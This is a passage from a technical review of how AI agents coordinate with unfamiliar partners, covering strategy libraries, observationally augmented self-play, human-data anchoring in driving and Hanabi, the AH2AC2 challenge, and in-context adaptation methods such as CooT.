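Leaving out one strategy is also a fairly mild test, because every partner in this pool is compatible with at least one other strategy. If both Holmesbot and Valuebot were missing, the best of the other five candidates would score only 2.1 with Holmesbot and 4.2 with Valuebot, so even perfect identification wouldn't help much.

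Zand and colleagues also trained one network to play with all seven partners. It scored between 1.1 and 6.0, far below the library method, but it is a weak baseline. Based on their cross-play scores, an agent that always played as MAPPO-2 would average 10.3 across the seven partners. The library method still did much better than this fixed strategy, averaging 18.1 when it had every partner's strategy.

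Recognising the partner matters far more among Zand's candidates than in Canaan's pool, where even perfect knowledge of the cell added only 0.7 points. Several of Zand's candidates score close to zero when paired with each other, so choosing the wrong one can ruin the game.

### Past teammates and intended subtasks

None of these three Hanabi agents watched its partner's games beforehand. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) describes PLASTIC, an agent that prepares by learning from experience with other teams. One version learns to predict how each past team behaves and plans its moves around those predictions. Another learns a response to each past team and chooses among them. The agent gathers evidence about a new team while playing with it. Barrett and colleagues tested the approach in simulated robot soccer and in a pursuit game.

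PLASTIC updates its weights more cautiously than Bayes' rule does:

new weight ∝ old weight × [1 − η × (1 − P(action | candidate))]

Because η is at most ½, a candidate that gave the action zero probability loses at most half its weight before rescaling, whereas Bayes' rule would eliminate it permanently. With η = ½, the three responses in the earlier example give weights of 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, compared with 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 under Bayes' rule. For the partner that matches no candidate, the 0.3 candidate has about 75% of the weight after 100 evenly split responses. An agent using PLASTIC's rule is slower to become falsely certain, but also slower to recognise a partner that is in the library.

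Bayesian Delegation, from *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), infers what a partner is currently trying to do. Its agents work in a small simulated kitchen, where a recipe breaks down into subtasks such as chopping a tomato or fetching a plate. Each agent considers the possible ways to divide the subtasks among the cooks and estimates how likely each cook's recent movements would be if that cook were efficiently pursuing a given subtask. If a partner walks towards the tomatoes, the agent puts more weight on divisions that give the partner the chopping, and it plans to do something else itself.

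The library here consists of subtasks taken from the recipe, so the agent needs no earlier experience of its partner. A few steps may be enough to show where a cook is heading. But the method relies on actions being visibly connected to their purpose. A yellow hint that means "play card 2" has no such connection, so an agent that assumed only that its partner was efficient couldn't work out what the hint meant.

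### One response for each group of partners

As a library grows, the designer has to prepare more responses, and the agent has to tell apart candidates that barely differ. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce both problems by grouping similar partners and training one response for each group. They measure the similarity of two teams, A and B, by how well their members play together:

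similarity(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

If both teams score 10 with their own members and the mixed pairs score 8, the similarity is 0.8.

They tested the method mainly in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. For each group, a neural network learns to predict the partner's current intention, such as picking up an onion. Another network learns from all the groups together and predicts the intention from what the partner has done so far. The agent chooses the group whose network makes predictions closest to those of this general network. It has no history when an episode begins, so it starts with a random response and gathers evidence during the episode's 400 steps.

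Ni and colleagues trained with ten partners and tested with ten others. In six of seven kitchens, their method matched or beat a single response trained with the whole pool. It did so in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In one difficult kitchen, its advantage grew as they increased the training pool from 5 to 75 partners.

They also tested a Bayesian method that updates its beliefs during the episode. It chose the same action as the teammate that had trained with the partner more often than their own method did, but it scored lower on average, which suggests that some disagreements affect the score much more than others.

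The held-out partners learned by the same method as the training partners, with different random bonuses added to their rewards. A partner that learned in a different way would be a harder test. The agent must also choose one of its groups even if none fits.

A small signalling game helps explain why a single trained response can do worse than choosing among specialised ones. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and scores 0 if he opts out. He then learns the right answer. As the pool of Alices grew, the single trained Bob settled into a fixed strategy, while the method that selected among specialised Bobs continued to adapt.

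The game gives Bob enough information to learn Alice's code. Suppose Alice uses one of the 24 possible codes consistently, and Bob opts out whenever guessing would lose points on average. Each round reveals the meaning of one signal, and once he knows three he can work out the fourth. He should expect about 13 of the 16 points without a library. A single network could in principle learn to play this way, so its poor results suggest a problem with training rather than a lack of evidence.

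### Partners who know more than one convention

The library method usually assumes that the partner will keep to one strategy. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) considers partners who can follow several conventions, some better than others. The agent then has to find out both which convention its partner is following now and which others it could follow.

They train agents at three levels:

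1. Agents at the lowest level learn through self-play and each follow one convention. Sriraman and colleagues sort them into conventions using their cross-play scores.
2. Each middle-level agent trains with partners from only some of the conventions, so it can adapt to those but not to the rest.
3. The final agent trains with both kinds of partner. It learns to try a more valuable convention and to give up if the partner doesn't follow.

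The final agent uses a network with memory, which learns to respond to its partner's behaviour within a single episode. It doesn't compute explicit weights for the candidates.

A made-up example shows when trying a better convention is worthwhile. A partner follows a convention that earns the team 0.5 points a round, and the game lasts 20 rounds. The agent can spend four rounds trying to lead the partner to a convention that earns 1 point a round, but the team scores nothing in those four rounds. If the attempt succeeds, the team scores 16. If it fails and the agent returns to the partner's convention, the team scores 8, compared with 10 for following from the start. The attempt raises the expected score if its chance of success is above 25%.

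Sriraman and colleagues used three tasks. In a matrix game, two players try to choose the same action out of eight over 20 rounds. In a rendezvous game, they meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object in one of five ways, passing it back and forth and changing tools. The table covers the versions in which every convention has a different value. The scores are percentages of each task's reward range, and 100% was not achievable because many partners couldn't follow the best convention.

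| Task | Fixed partners, best rival | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best rival | ConventionPlay with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

These figures are for the version of ConventionPlay that finds conventions by clustering. The large gap in Task-Relay comes from a deadlock in which each player waits for the other to commit to a way of building the object. ConventionPlay's agent breaks the deadlock by taking the lead.

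Sriraman and colleagues put the performance loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5%, but it can be higher. In the matrix game, they paired agents with a partner that always chose the least valuable action. Most rival methods matched the partner within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six rounds, or 15% to 30% of the game. ConventionPlay reached about 86% of what was achievable with the fixed partners in that game, compared with 95% for the strongest rivals.

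These results come from the October 2026 paper, which expands on a workshop paper of the same title that Sriraman and colleagues released in April. The April paper did not include Task-Relay, compared fewer rival methods and used three training runs instead of five. It also chose the middle-level agents' training partners by their self-play scores, which can't distinguish two conventions of equal value. In that paper, ConventionPlay did about as well as its rivals or better with fixed partners, so the loss in performance from trying other conventions became clear only in the larger study.

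If a team always uses the same convention, its records can't show whether the members could switch to a better one, so a newcomer would have to find that out during play.

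## Can a few observations steer training towards the right convention?

An agent with no library of strategies can use recorded games while it is still training. A few recorded actions could push self-play training towards the convention that the agent's future teammates use.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) developed this idea for an agent that has to join an existing group. Its method, observationally augmented self-play (OSP), combines self-play training with a small amount of imitation.

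### Using the data to choose an equilibrium

A small amount of data can be enough for OSP because it assumes that the group already plays some equilibrium. Suppose a road has 100 places where a driver can keep left or right. There are 2<sup>100</sup> complete rules a driver might follow, and seeing what drivers do at two places still leaves 2<sup>98</sup>. But if the only equilibria are "always left" and "always right", one observation is enough to tell which one the group plays.

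In a very small game, the agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the recorded actions most probable:

maximise Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>(s,a) in D<sub>i</sub></sub> log π<sub>i</sub>(a | s), where each π<sub>i</sub> is a best response to the other players' policies

Here D<sub>i</sub> is the set of recorded situations s and actions a for player i. Most games have far too many policies for this search, so OSP trains all the players in a simulator instead. Each player i tries to maximise:

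J<sub>i</sub>(π) + λ Σ<sub>(s,a) in D<sub>i</sub></sub> log π<sub>i</sub>(a | s)

J<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected score, and λ sets the weight of the recorded actions. A recorded action adds −0.69 to the sum if the policy gives it a probability of 50%, and −4.6 if the policy gives it 1%. The incentive to change the policy is therefore strongest where it gives a very low probability to what the group really does. Lerer and Peysakhovich set λ to 1 in their experiments.

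The simulated teammates also train on the recorded actions for their own seats. The newcomer therefore practises with partners that are moving towards the group's convention too, and learns to respond to them in situations the records don't cover.

The assumption can fail, as it would for a team of two copies of Flawed, the reckless Hanabi program. OSP might then prepare the newcomer for more sensible partners than it will meet.

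### Basins of attraction

Where self-play training ends up depends partly on where it starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which training reaches it. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied these basins under a simple training rule, best-response dynamics, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy.

In a made-up example, two drivers choose left or right at each of five junctions. The penalty for changing sides is so large that the best response is always to stay on the side the other driver uses at most junctions. Of the 32 possible starting policies, the 16 with left at three or more junctions lead to "always left", and the other 16 lead to "always right".

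Suppose the newcomer has seen the group keep left at the first junction. It still draws a random starting policy, but it sets that junction to left before training. Training then leads to "always left" if at least two of the other four junctions also start as left, which is true for 22 of the 32 starting policies. If the newcomer has seen the group keep left at two junctions, the number rises to 28, and with three it is all 32.

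Theorem 1 in Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper generalises this to games with Markov strategic complements. In these games, if one player's policy moves weakly closer to any equilibrium convention A, so does the other player's best response. One policy is weakly closer to A than another if, in every situation, it takes either the other policy's action or A's action.

If the condition holds and best-response dynamics always converge, the theorem guarantees two things:

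- Filling in recorded actions from A never removes a starting policy from A's basin.
- There is at least one situation whose recorded action makes the basin strictly larger.

For the first part, suppose a starting policy already leads to A. Filling in recorded actions moves it closer to A, so the partner's best response is at least as close to A as before, as is the best response to that, and so on. The modified sequence therefore reaches A no later than the original does.

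For the second part, we start with a policy that doesn't lead to A and change its actions to A's, one situation at a time. We end with A itself, which is in its own basin, so one of these changes must move the policy into that basin. A record of A's action in that situation would have done the same.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. In the junction example, a driver who starts with right everywhere needs three observations, while one who starts with left at two junctions may need only one.

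It also covers only the starting point of a simple training rule, and a designer can't set a neural network's action in one situation without affecting its actions in others. OSP therefore applies the recorded actions throughout training, but forcing players to follow the records risks creating new equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five players who choose A or B and each earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. If one player must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four gains by switching.

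Gradually reducing λ to zero would remove the extra equilibria by the end of training. In the paper's experiments, though, keeping λ constant didn't seem to cause problems.

### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

The traffic experiment puts ten agents on a grid. Each agent sees only its surroundings and the direction of its goal. It gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent or 0.1 for hitting a wall. In 20 separate training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right.

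Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a newcomer with OSP and placed it among nine agents that had already settled on a convention. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for the newcomer to learn to drive on the same side of the road as the group. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play produced a poor driver.

In the language experiment, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move there. Agents from separately trained pairs generally used different symbols and scored badly together. OSP reached high scores in either role with relatively few observations. Imitation alone also worked for the speaker, but it failed badly for the listener, even with hundreds of observations.

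In the third experiment, two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each earns 5, but an agent that reaches it alone earns nothing. Hunting together is the better equilibrium, but untrained agents move at random and almost never reach the stag together, so they learn to collect plants. None of the pairs trained in the ordinary way learned to hunt.

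To create partners that did hunt, Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the rewards during the partners' training, so that plants were worth nothing and reaching the stag alone earned 0.1. They then used OSP to train newcomers under the original rewards, with samples of these hunters' actions. With a moderate amount of data, the newcomers often learned to hunt. They scored higher than a pair of ordinary agents that had trained together, because that pair only collected plants.

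The stag hunt result is the strongest of the three. In traffic, ordinary self-play would find the right convention in some runs, so a designer could train several agents and keep the one that best fits the records. That approach would fail in the stag hunt because no ordinary run produces an agent that hunts the stag.

### Why imitation alone fails

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning that copies recorded actions. In the language experiment, it is enough for the speaker but not for the listener. The speaker only has to learn which symbol goes with each of the three landmarks, and a few observations can cover all three. The listener has to learn how to move from any position towards any landmark, and a small set of records covers very few of those cases.

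A clone's errors also build up, because one wrong move can take it into a situation that the records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. An OSP listener can practise moving in the simulator indefinitely, so it needs the records only to learn what the symbols mean.

Hanabi is harder still. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 two-player games from hanab.live, and it lost all three lives in every game it played with a copy of itself. A clone of a level 5 off-belief agent, trained on a similar amount of data, lost all three lives in 97.2% of its games, so the failure isn't limited to clones of human players.

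Fukushima and Puphal paired the human clone with a level 5 agent for 500 games to find out which conventions the clone had kept. When the clone played its newest card immediately after a colour hint about that card, its convention gap was 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. The clone seemed to lack the rarer conventions. After a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. When it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time.

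Plays of that last kind make up only about 1% of plays in the training games, so the clone had few examples to learn from. The choice of partner may also have hurt it, because Level 5 agents hardly ever use the finesse. Even a perfect copy of a human player might see a finesse where its partner intended none.

More data made the clones of level 5 resemble the original more closely. As the training set grew from 1,858 games to 20,000, the correlation between the clone's gaps and the original's across situations rose from 0.842 to 0.967.

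### Getting more from each example

*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) extends OSP with a second kind of data, actions recorded without the situations that led to them. An adversary network learns to tell the group's actions from the newcomer's. The newcomer trains to fool it, and so learns to use each action about as often as the group does.

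In the simplified colour game, where a hinter names one of five colours to point to one of five positions, there are 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 possible rules if different positions can share a colour. Suppose the playable card is equally often in each position, and the newcomer has a long list of the team's hints but not the hands. If every colour appears equally often, the newcomer can rule out all but the 120 rules that use each colour once. The list can't narrow these down further, because it doesn't connect any colour to a position. To learn which rule the team uses, the newcomer needs paired examples, which show the situation and the action together.

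The experiments showed the same limit. In one, a speaker guides a partner to a hidden target by sending messages of 128 numbers. The newcomer received 4,096 messages without their situations, plus zero to six examples that paired a message with its situation. With no paired examples or just one, it couldn't match messages to situations. With two, three or four, it did better than both OSP and cloning. Across their three tasks, Tucker and colleagues found that at some amounts of data their method matched rivals that had twice as many paired examples.

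Records of Hanabi games usually show the situation along with each action, so this method would add less in Hanabi. It could be more useful where an observer can see what people do but not what they know, such as when a visitor watches traffic in a foreign country.

### Thirty minutes of driving

A more recent driving study measured how the results change with the amount of human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a clone on recorded driving. They then train a new policy through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone:

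expected score − λ × KL(clone ‖ policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the new policy and the clone assign probabilities to the available actions, and it is zero when they agree. OSP compares the agent with the group only in recorded situations. The KL penalty applies in every situation the new policy reaches, but where there are no records, it depends on how well the clone generalizes.

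The policy trained on 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The test put one simulated car into recorded traffic, where every other road user followed its original path.

| Human driving used | Reached goal safely | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
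| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. A model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6%. With only ten minutes of data, there were fewer at-fault collisions than with self-play alone but more collisions overall. A clone trained on so little data may be a poor guide in many situations, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards it.

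Every policy with a human anchor also left the road more often than the policy without one. The recorded traffic didn't react to the simulated car, so the test shows whether the car fits in with human driving, but not whether real drivers could predict what it would do.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

In Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi challenge, developers can train an agent on 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The agent then plays 1,000 games with hidden human proxies, which are trained to imitate people. Developers must register each evaluation in advance, and their access key works only once, so they can't keep adjusting an agent until it suits the proxies.

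Dizdarević and colleagues trained the proxies on a much larger private collection of 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. They built two proxies for each team size. They first trained a clone with a memory of the game so far, shuffling the colours so that it wouldn't attach a meaning to any particular colour. They then improved the clone through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone, much as in the driving study.

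The second stage was necessary because the clones were fragile. Even with all this data, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games played with copies of themselves, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. After the second stage, every proxy scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of its games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, and the three-player proxies 20.9 and 21.2.

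Self-play could have replaced the human conventions with new ones, so Dizdarević and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- The two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in games they hadn't seen, compared with 67% for the clones. With three players, the figures were 44% and 51%.
- The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played.
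- The clones generally did better with the proxies than with copies of themselves, so the two still understood each other.
- In one game that the researchers went through move by move, the proxies followed the community's published conventions 88% of the time.

Given these checks, the proxies probably play in a recognisably human way. But the study didn't include games between the proxies and people, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate test. Fukushima and Puphal's clones were trained on far less data, so they don't settle whether the proxies kept rare conventions such as the finesse. If the proxies lost these conventions, the challenge would be too easy for agents that don't know them either.

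A further experiment varied the strength of the penalty. Each run started from the same clone, which predicted 67% of human moves. With no penalty, the trained agent played well with itself but predicted only 33% of human moves and cooperated poorly with the clone. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the agent predicted 63% of human moves and reached a perfect score in 1,821 of 5,000 games, compared with 143 for the agent trained without a penalty.

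Theorem 1 concerns the effect of a better starting point. In this experiment, training that started from a policy based on more than 100,000 games still drifted away from the human conventions unless the penalty prevented it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact best responses and a group at an equilibrium, but it suggests that agents in complex games need the human data throughout training.

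### What the small dataset was worth

Dizdarević and colleagues tested several methods on the challenge. For the agents that used the small dataset, they trained on 1,000 games per team size and used the other released games to compare versions. A game scored zero if the team lost all three lives.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
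| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone, full data | Private collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
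| Proxies with each other | Private collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent to cooperate with a large group of self-play agents, including earlier versions of each. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no training in Hanabi, chose its moves from a written description of the game.

The best two-player agent used no human data. It was trained with off-belief learning, which builds conventions from the literal meaning of hints, and it scored 1.6 points more than the best method that used the small dataset. Its conventions overlap with the community's most common ones, such as playing a card straight after a colour hint about it, so the agent had already learned much of what it could have learned from the human games.

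The human games still helped. Ordinary self-play scored 10.16, while the best response to a clone trained on 1,000 of them scored 19.41. Using the full private collection, about 100 times as much data, added only 3.2 more points, which brought the score within 0.2 of the proxies' own average. None of the tested agents combined off-belief learning with the human games, so we don't know whether 1,000 games would improve an agent that already plays well with strangers.

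Predicting people's moves turned out to be a different skill from cooperating with them. The two-player clone predicted 46% of human moves and scored 2.12, while the best response to such a clone predicted 25% and scored 19.41. An agent can do well by making moves that people understand, even if they would have chosen different ones. A clone may make the human move most of the time and still lose the game through a few bad plays.

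Some agents' scores also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. Other-play had a two-player median of 19 but a mean of 13.91, so it did well in more than half of its games and very badly in many others. DeepSeek-R1's median was zero with two players, even when the prompt described the community's conventions.

### A different order with three players

With three players, the score of the best response to a clone fell from 19.41 to 11.89, and self-play with the penalty scored higher. A likely reason is that the clones played poorly. Three-player clones lost most of their games even when trained on the full private collection, and those trained on 1,000 games were presumably worse. An agent can't learn much from partners who keep ending the game early. Self-play with a penalty uses the clone only as a starting point and a guide, so its simulated partners can improve during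 training.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest three-player score apart from the agents that used the private data, but its lead of 0.6 points is uncertain because it played only 100 games. If about a fifth of its games scored zero and the rest about 18, the standard error would be around 0.7. Off-belief learning has no three-player score because Dizdarević and colleagues didn't have a trained three-player agent, so the language model wasn't compared with the method that won with two players.

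As of December 2026, no other scores appear to have been published. The organisers' overview of the challenge (AH2AC2) lists only the same initial results. Language models have improved a great deal since DeepSeek-R1, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

### A community's games and one team's games

Ten games may be useful even though they are only 1% of the 1,000 that these agents trained on, because all ten can show the same team's habits, while the 1,000 came from many different pairs.

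How much a few observed games help depends on the team. Fukushima and Puphal found that human pairs with only one game together in the dataset had an average convention gap of 23.6 points, not far below the 26.6 of pairs with five or more. People on hanab.live seem to share most of their conventions before they play together, so other people's games are a good guide to how a particular pair will play. For a self-play agent with private conventions, other teams' games would be almost no help, and even a few of its own could help a lot.

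Nobody appears to have tried OSP on ten games from one Hanabi team. One obstacle is the amount of training required. OSP trains a new agent for each convention it has to learn, and in the small traffic game this took 800,000 simulated episodes. The recommended minimum in the ten-game protocol is 100 different sets of games per team, so evaluating an agent with a single partner would take at least 100 training runs.

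## Can an agent adapt while it plays?

An agent can also learn about its partner after they have started playing. It can keep training its network on the games they play together, but this has taken thousands of games or more. Or it can leave the network unchanged and use the earlier games as an extra input, which has worked within about 15 games in a simulated kitchen.

### Learning by further training

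In their 2023 study, Nekoei and colleagues let trained Hanabi agents continue training with partners they had never met. They measured progress with adaptation regret, which adds up the points an agent misses while it adapts:

R<sub>T</sub>(i, j) = T × B<sub>j</sub> − E[C<sub>ij</sub>(1) + C<sub>ij</sub>(2) + … + C<sub>ij</sub>(T)]

C<sub>ij</sub>(t) is the score of learner i with partner j at step t, T is the number of steps so far, and B<sub>j</sub> is an upper limit on the score with that partner. E is the expected value.

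Suppose the upper limit is 20. One learner scores 15 in every game. Another starts at 0 and gains 4 points per game until it reaches 20. After ten games, the improving learner has a regret of 60 and the other has 50, even though the improving learner has scored 20 since its sixth game. Their regrets are equal after 12 games, and the improving learner's is lower from then on. Because an agent can have low regret without adapting, Nekoei and colleagues also reported the scores at several points during training.

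They used Hanabi's maximum score of 25 as the upper limit. This penalises a learner for points nobody could have earned. If even the best response to a partner scores only 15, that partner adds at least 10 points of regret per game. They found that other limits hardly changed the average regret.

The partners came from a pool of strong agents with 16 network designs, and their networks stayed fixed throughout. Nekoei and colleagues chose three sets of partners with different levels of diversity. They also picked one learner at random from each of five training methods:

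- Independent Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the score that will follow each of its actions and treats its partner as part of the environment.
- Value decomposition, which adds the players' separate estimates together to judge their joint action.
- Independent Q-learning with other-play.
- Value decomposition with other-play.
- Off-belief learning.

Whatever its original method, every learner used independent Q-learning to adapt. Each score was an average over 1,000 games.

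None of the learners adapted quickly, but the paper gives different figures for how much experience they needed. The figure is millions of samples in the published abstract, millions of episodes in the results section, and at least thousands of episodes, even with careful tuning, in the conclusion. An episode is a whole game. If a sample is a single turn, a million samples would be about 15,000 two-player games. The safest reading is that these agents needed at least thousands of games, hundreds of times the ten that the protocol allows.

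### Why simple Q-learners kept up

Off-belief learning produced the best final scores, but the Q-learner often adapted just as fast at first. With the most diverse partners, both agents started from about the same score. The Q-learner was ahead at 20,000 steps or episodes (the paper labels the scale as both), and the off-belief agent had overtaken it by 200,000. With the two less diverse sets of partners, the off-belief agent was also behind at 20,000, but it had started from a much lower score.

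Nekoei and colleagues point out that none of the five methods teaches an agent to adapt quickly. Off-belief learning prepares an agent for partners who interpret hints much as the agent does, but gives it no practice at noticing that a partner uses hints differently or at changing its own play in response.

Using the same updates for every learner may also have favoured the Q-learner. An off-belief agent learns to estimate scores while treating past hints as random, so ordinary Q-learning has to revise those estimates to fit what happens with the new partner. The Q-learner's estimates already came from ordinary Q-learning. This explanation is plausible but untested.

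Some of the slowness came from the training set-up. The default settings ran 80 threads with 80 games each, so a learner had 6,400 games in progress before it finished one. Reducing both numbers to about 20 helped because the network then updated more often per game. Reducing them to 5 or 10 made adaptation worse, possibly because the stored games became too similar. A slightly higher learning rate also helped.

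Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, found the same weakness in the cooking game Overcooked. After a trained agent continued training for 50 games with each unfamiliar partner, its average return across five kitchens rose only from 56.2 to 56.3 points (most soups are worth 20). They also tried several learning rates in one kitchen. The three lowest gave averages between 28 and 30 points, and the highest gave 22.

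A small update to the agent's weights barely changes what it does, but a large one can damage skills it already has, because the same weights control its behaviour in many situations. For example, a Hanabi agent that needs to change only its response to yellow hints could forget how to respond to red ones.

### Compressing a partner's games into a code

An agent can adapt without changing its weights if its network takes information about the partner as an input. One approach is to train an encoder, a network that turns a record of play into a short list of numbers called a code. The agent's policy takes this code and the current situation as inputs. The policy trains with many partners and learns to act differently depending on the code, so only the code has to change when the agent meets a new partner.

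Three methods build this code in different ways:

- LIAM (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) learns a representation of the partner from the agent's own local view of their interaction.
- PECAN (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses previous games to estimate the partner's skill level and chooses a response for that level, as Ni and colleagues describe it.
- PACE (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to recognise from the code which training partner the agent is playing with. During training, the agent also earns a bonus for actions that help to identify the partner, so it learns to probe.

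Each code can leave out something the agent needs. Two Hanabi teams can be equally strong but use yellow hints to point to different cards, so an estimate of skill wouldn't tell them apart. A classifier's code needs only enough information to distinguish the training partners, so if they discard at different rates, it can leave out how they use hints. A new partner may then get the code of a training partner that discards about as often but uses hints quite differently.

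Some encoders learn by reconstructing the recorded play from the code, and every part of the record counts equally. An encoder trained this way could fail to encode what a rare signal means, such as agent B's yellow hints, and still reconstruct nearly everything else.

Wang and colleagues tested two agents of this kind in Overcooked. They started from Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which trains a single agent to cooperate with a varied pool of partners. This agent earned, on average, 0.44 times as much as the best response to each test partner. Adding an encoder that learns by reconstruction lowered the ratio to 0.29, and also adding PACE's classifier and bonus lowered it to 0.24.

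Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain the result for the reconstruction encoder. Wang and colleagues tried seven configurations in one kitchen, and the best did worse than the original across all five kitchens. But they adapted both agents from earlier ideas as baselines for their own new method, and they didn't test LIAM or PECAN. The results show that a code can make an agent worse, but other codes might not.

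### How CooT learns to use past games

CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the action that the best response to this partner would take. The network takes the current situation and the records of up to five games as input, without first compressing the games into a separate code.

Wang and colleagues gave each partner preferences, hidden from its teammate, by rewarding or penalizing it for particular events. A partner might gain 10 points for picking up an onion, lose 20 for picking up a dish, or receive a small bonus for standing still. If a partner avoids dishes, its teammate does best to fetch them. Each partner trained with a teammate that learned the best response to it.

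CooT then learned from 36 such pairs in each kitchen:

1. Wang and colleagues took five games played by one of the pairs.
2. They drew a separate situation at random from the recorded data.
3. CooT saw the five games and the situation, and predicted what that partner's best response would do.
4. Training raised the probability that CooT gave to the correct action.

They used 125 sets of five games for each pair and 70 situations for each set, which makes 315,000 examples per kitchen.

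Because the situation is separate from the five games, CooT can't find the answer by continuing the last game. It has to infer this partner's preferences from those games. In the same situation, the right move may be to fetch a plate with a partner that avoids dishes, but to fetch an onion with another partner.

CooT's training examples give the right action for each partner separately. An agent that trains by playing with a whole pool of partners gets less direct instruction. It can settle on a single general strategy because this is easier to learn, as in Ni and colleagues' signalling game.

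CooT has no stored games when it is first paired with a new partner. After each game, it stores its observation, action and reward from every step, and it keeps only the five most recent games. Its weights never change, so everything it learns about its partner comes from these records.

### Where CooT gained

Wang and colleagues tested CooT in each kitchen with 10 or 15 partners it hadn't trained with, playing 50 games with each. The table shows the average return as a share of what the best response to each partner earned. MEP (Maximum Entropy Population) is another method that trains one agent with a varied pool of partners. The clone learned from the same data as CooT but took only the current situation as input.

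| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | MEP | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Bothway Coordination | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

CooT averaged 0.57, compared with 0.44 for HSP, the best method that trains with a pool. It had no advantage over HSP in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks have largely separate workspaces, or in the basic Coordination Ring.

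Most of CooT's lead over HSP comes from the Bothway Coordination kitchen. Without it, CooT averages 0.47 and HSP 0.42. In Bothway Coordination, the clone scored 0.94 with no information about its partner, so copying good cooks was apparently enough and CooT hardly needed to adapt.

The kitchen with several recipes provides much better evidence of adaptation. CooT scored 0.50 there, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary clone and 0.25 for a clone with memory of only the current game. Past games clearly helped when the cooks had to agree on what to make as well as who should do each job.

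In Coordination Ring, Wang and colleagues also compared CooT with PLASTIC, which judges which known teammate its partner resembles and plays the response prepared for that teammate. PLASTIC averaged 19.4 points, compared with 38.3 for CooT and 26.2 for the ordinary clone, which uses no information about the partner. PLASTIC may have done worse than the clone because the test partners were too different from the teammates in its library.

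CooT also did well in a simulated football exercise with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. It controlled one attacker and had to adapt to the other two. It scored 2.50 goals per episode, compared with 1.97 for the clone and 1.46 for HSP. Its results varied by about 0.6 goals between training runs, so its lead over the clone is uncertain.

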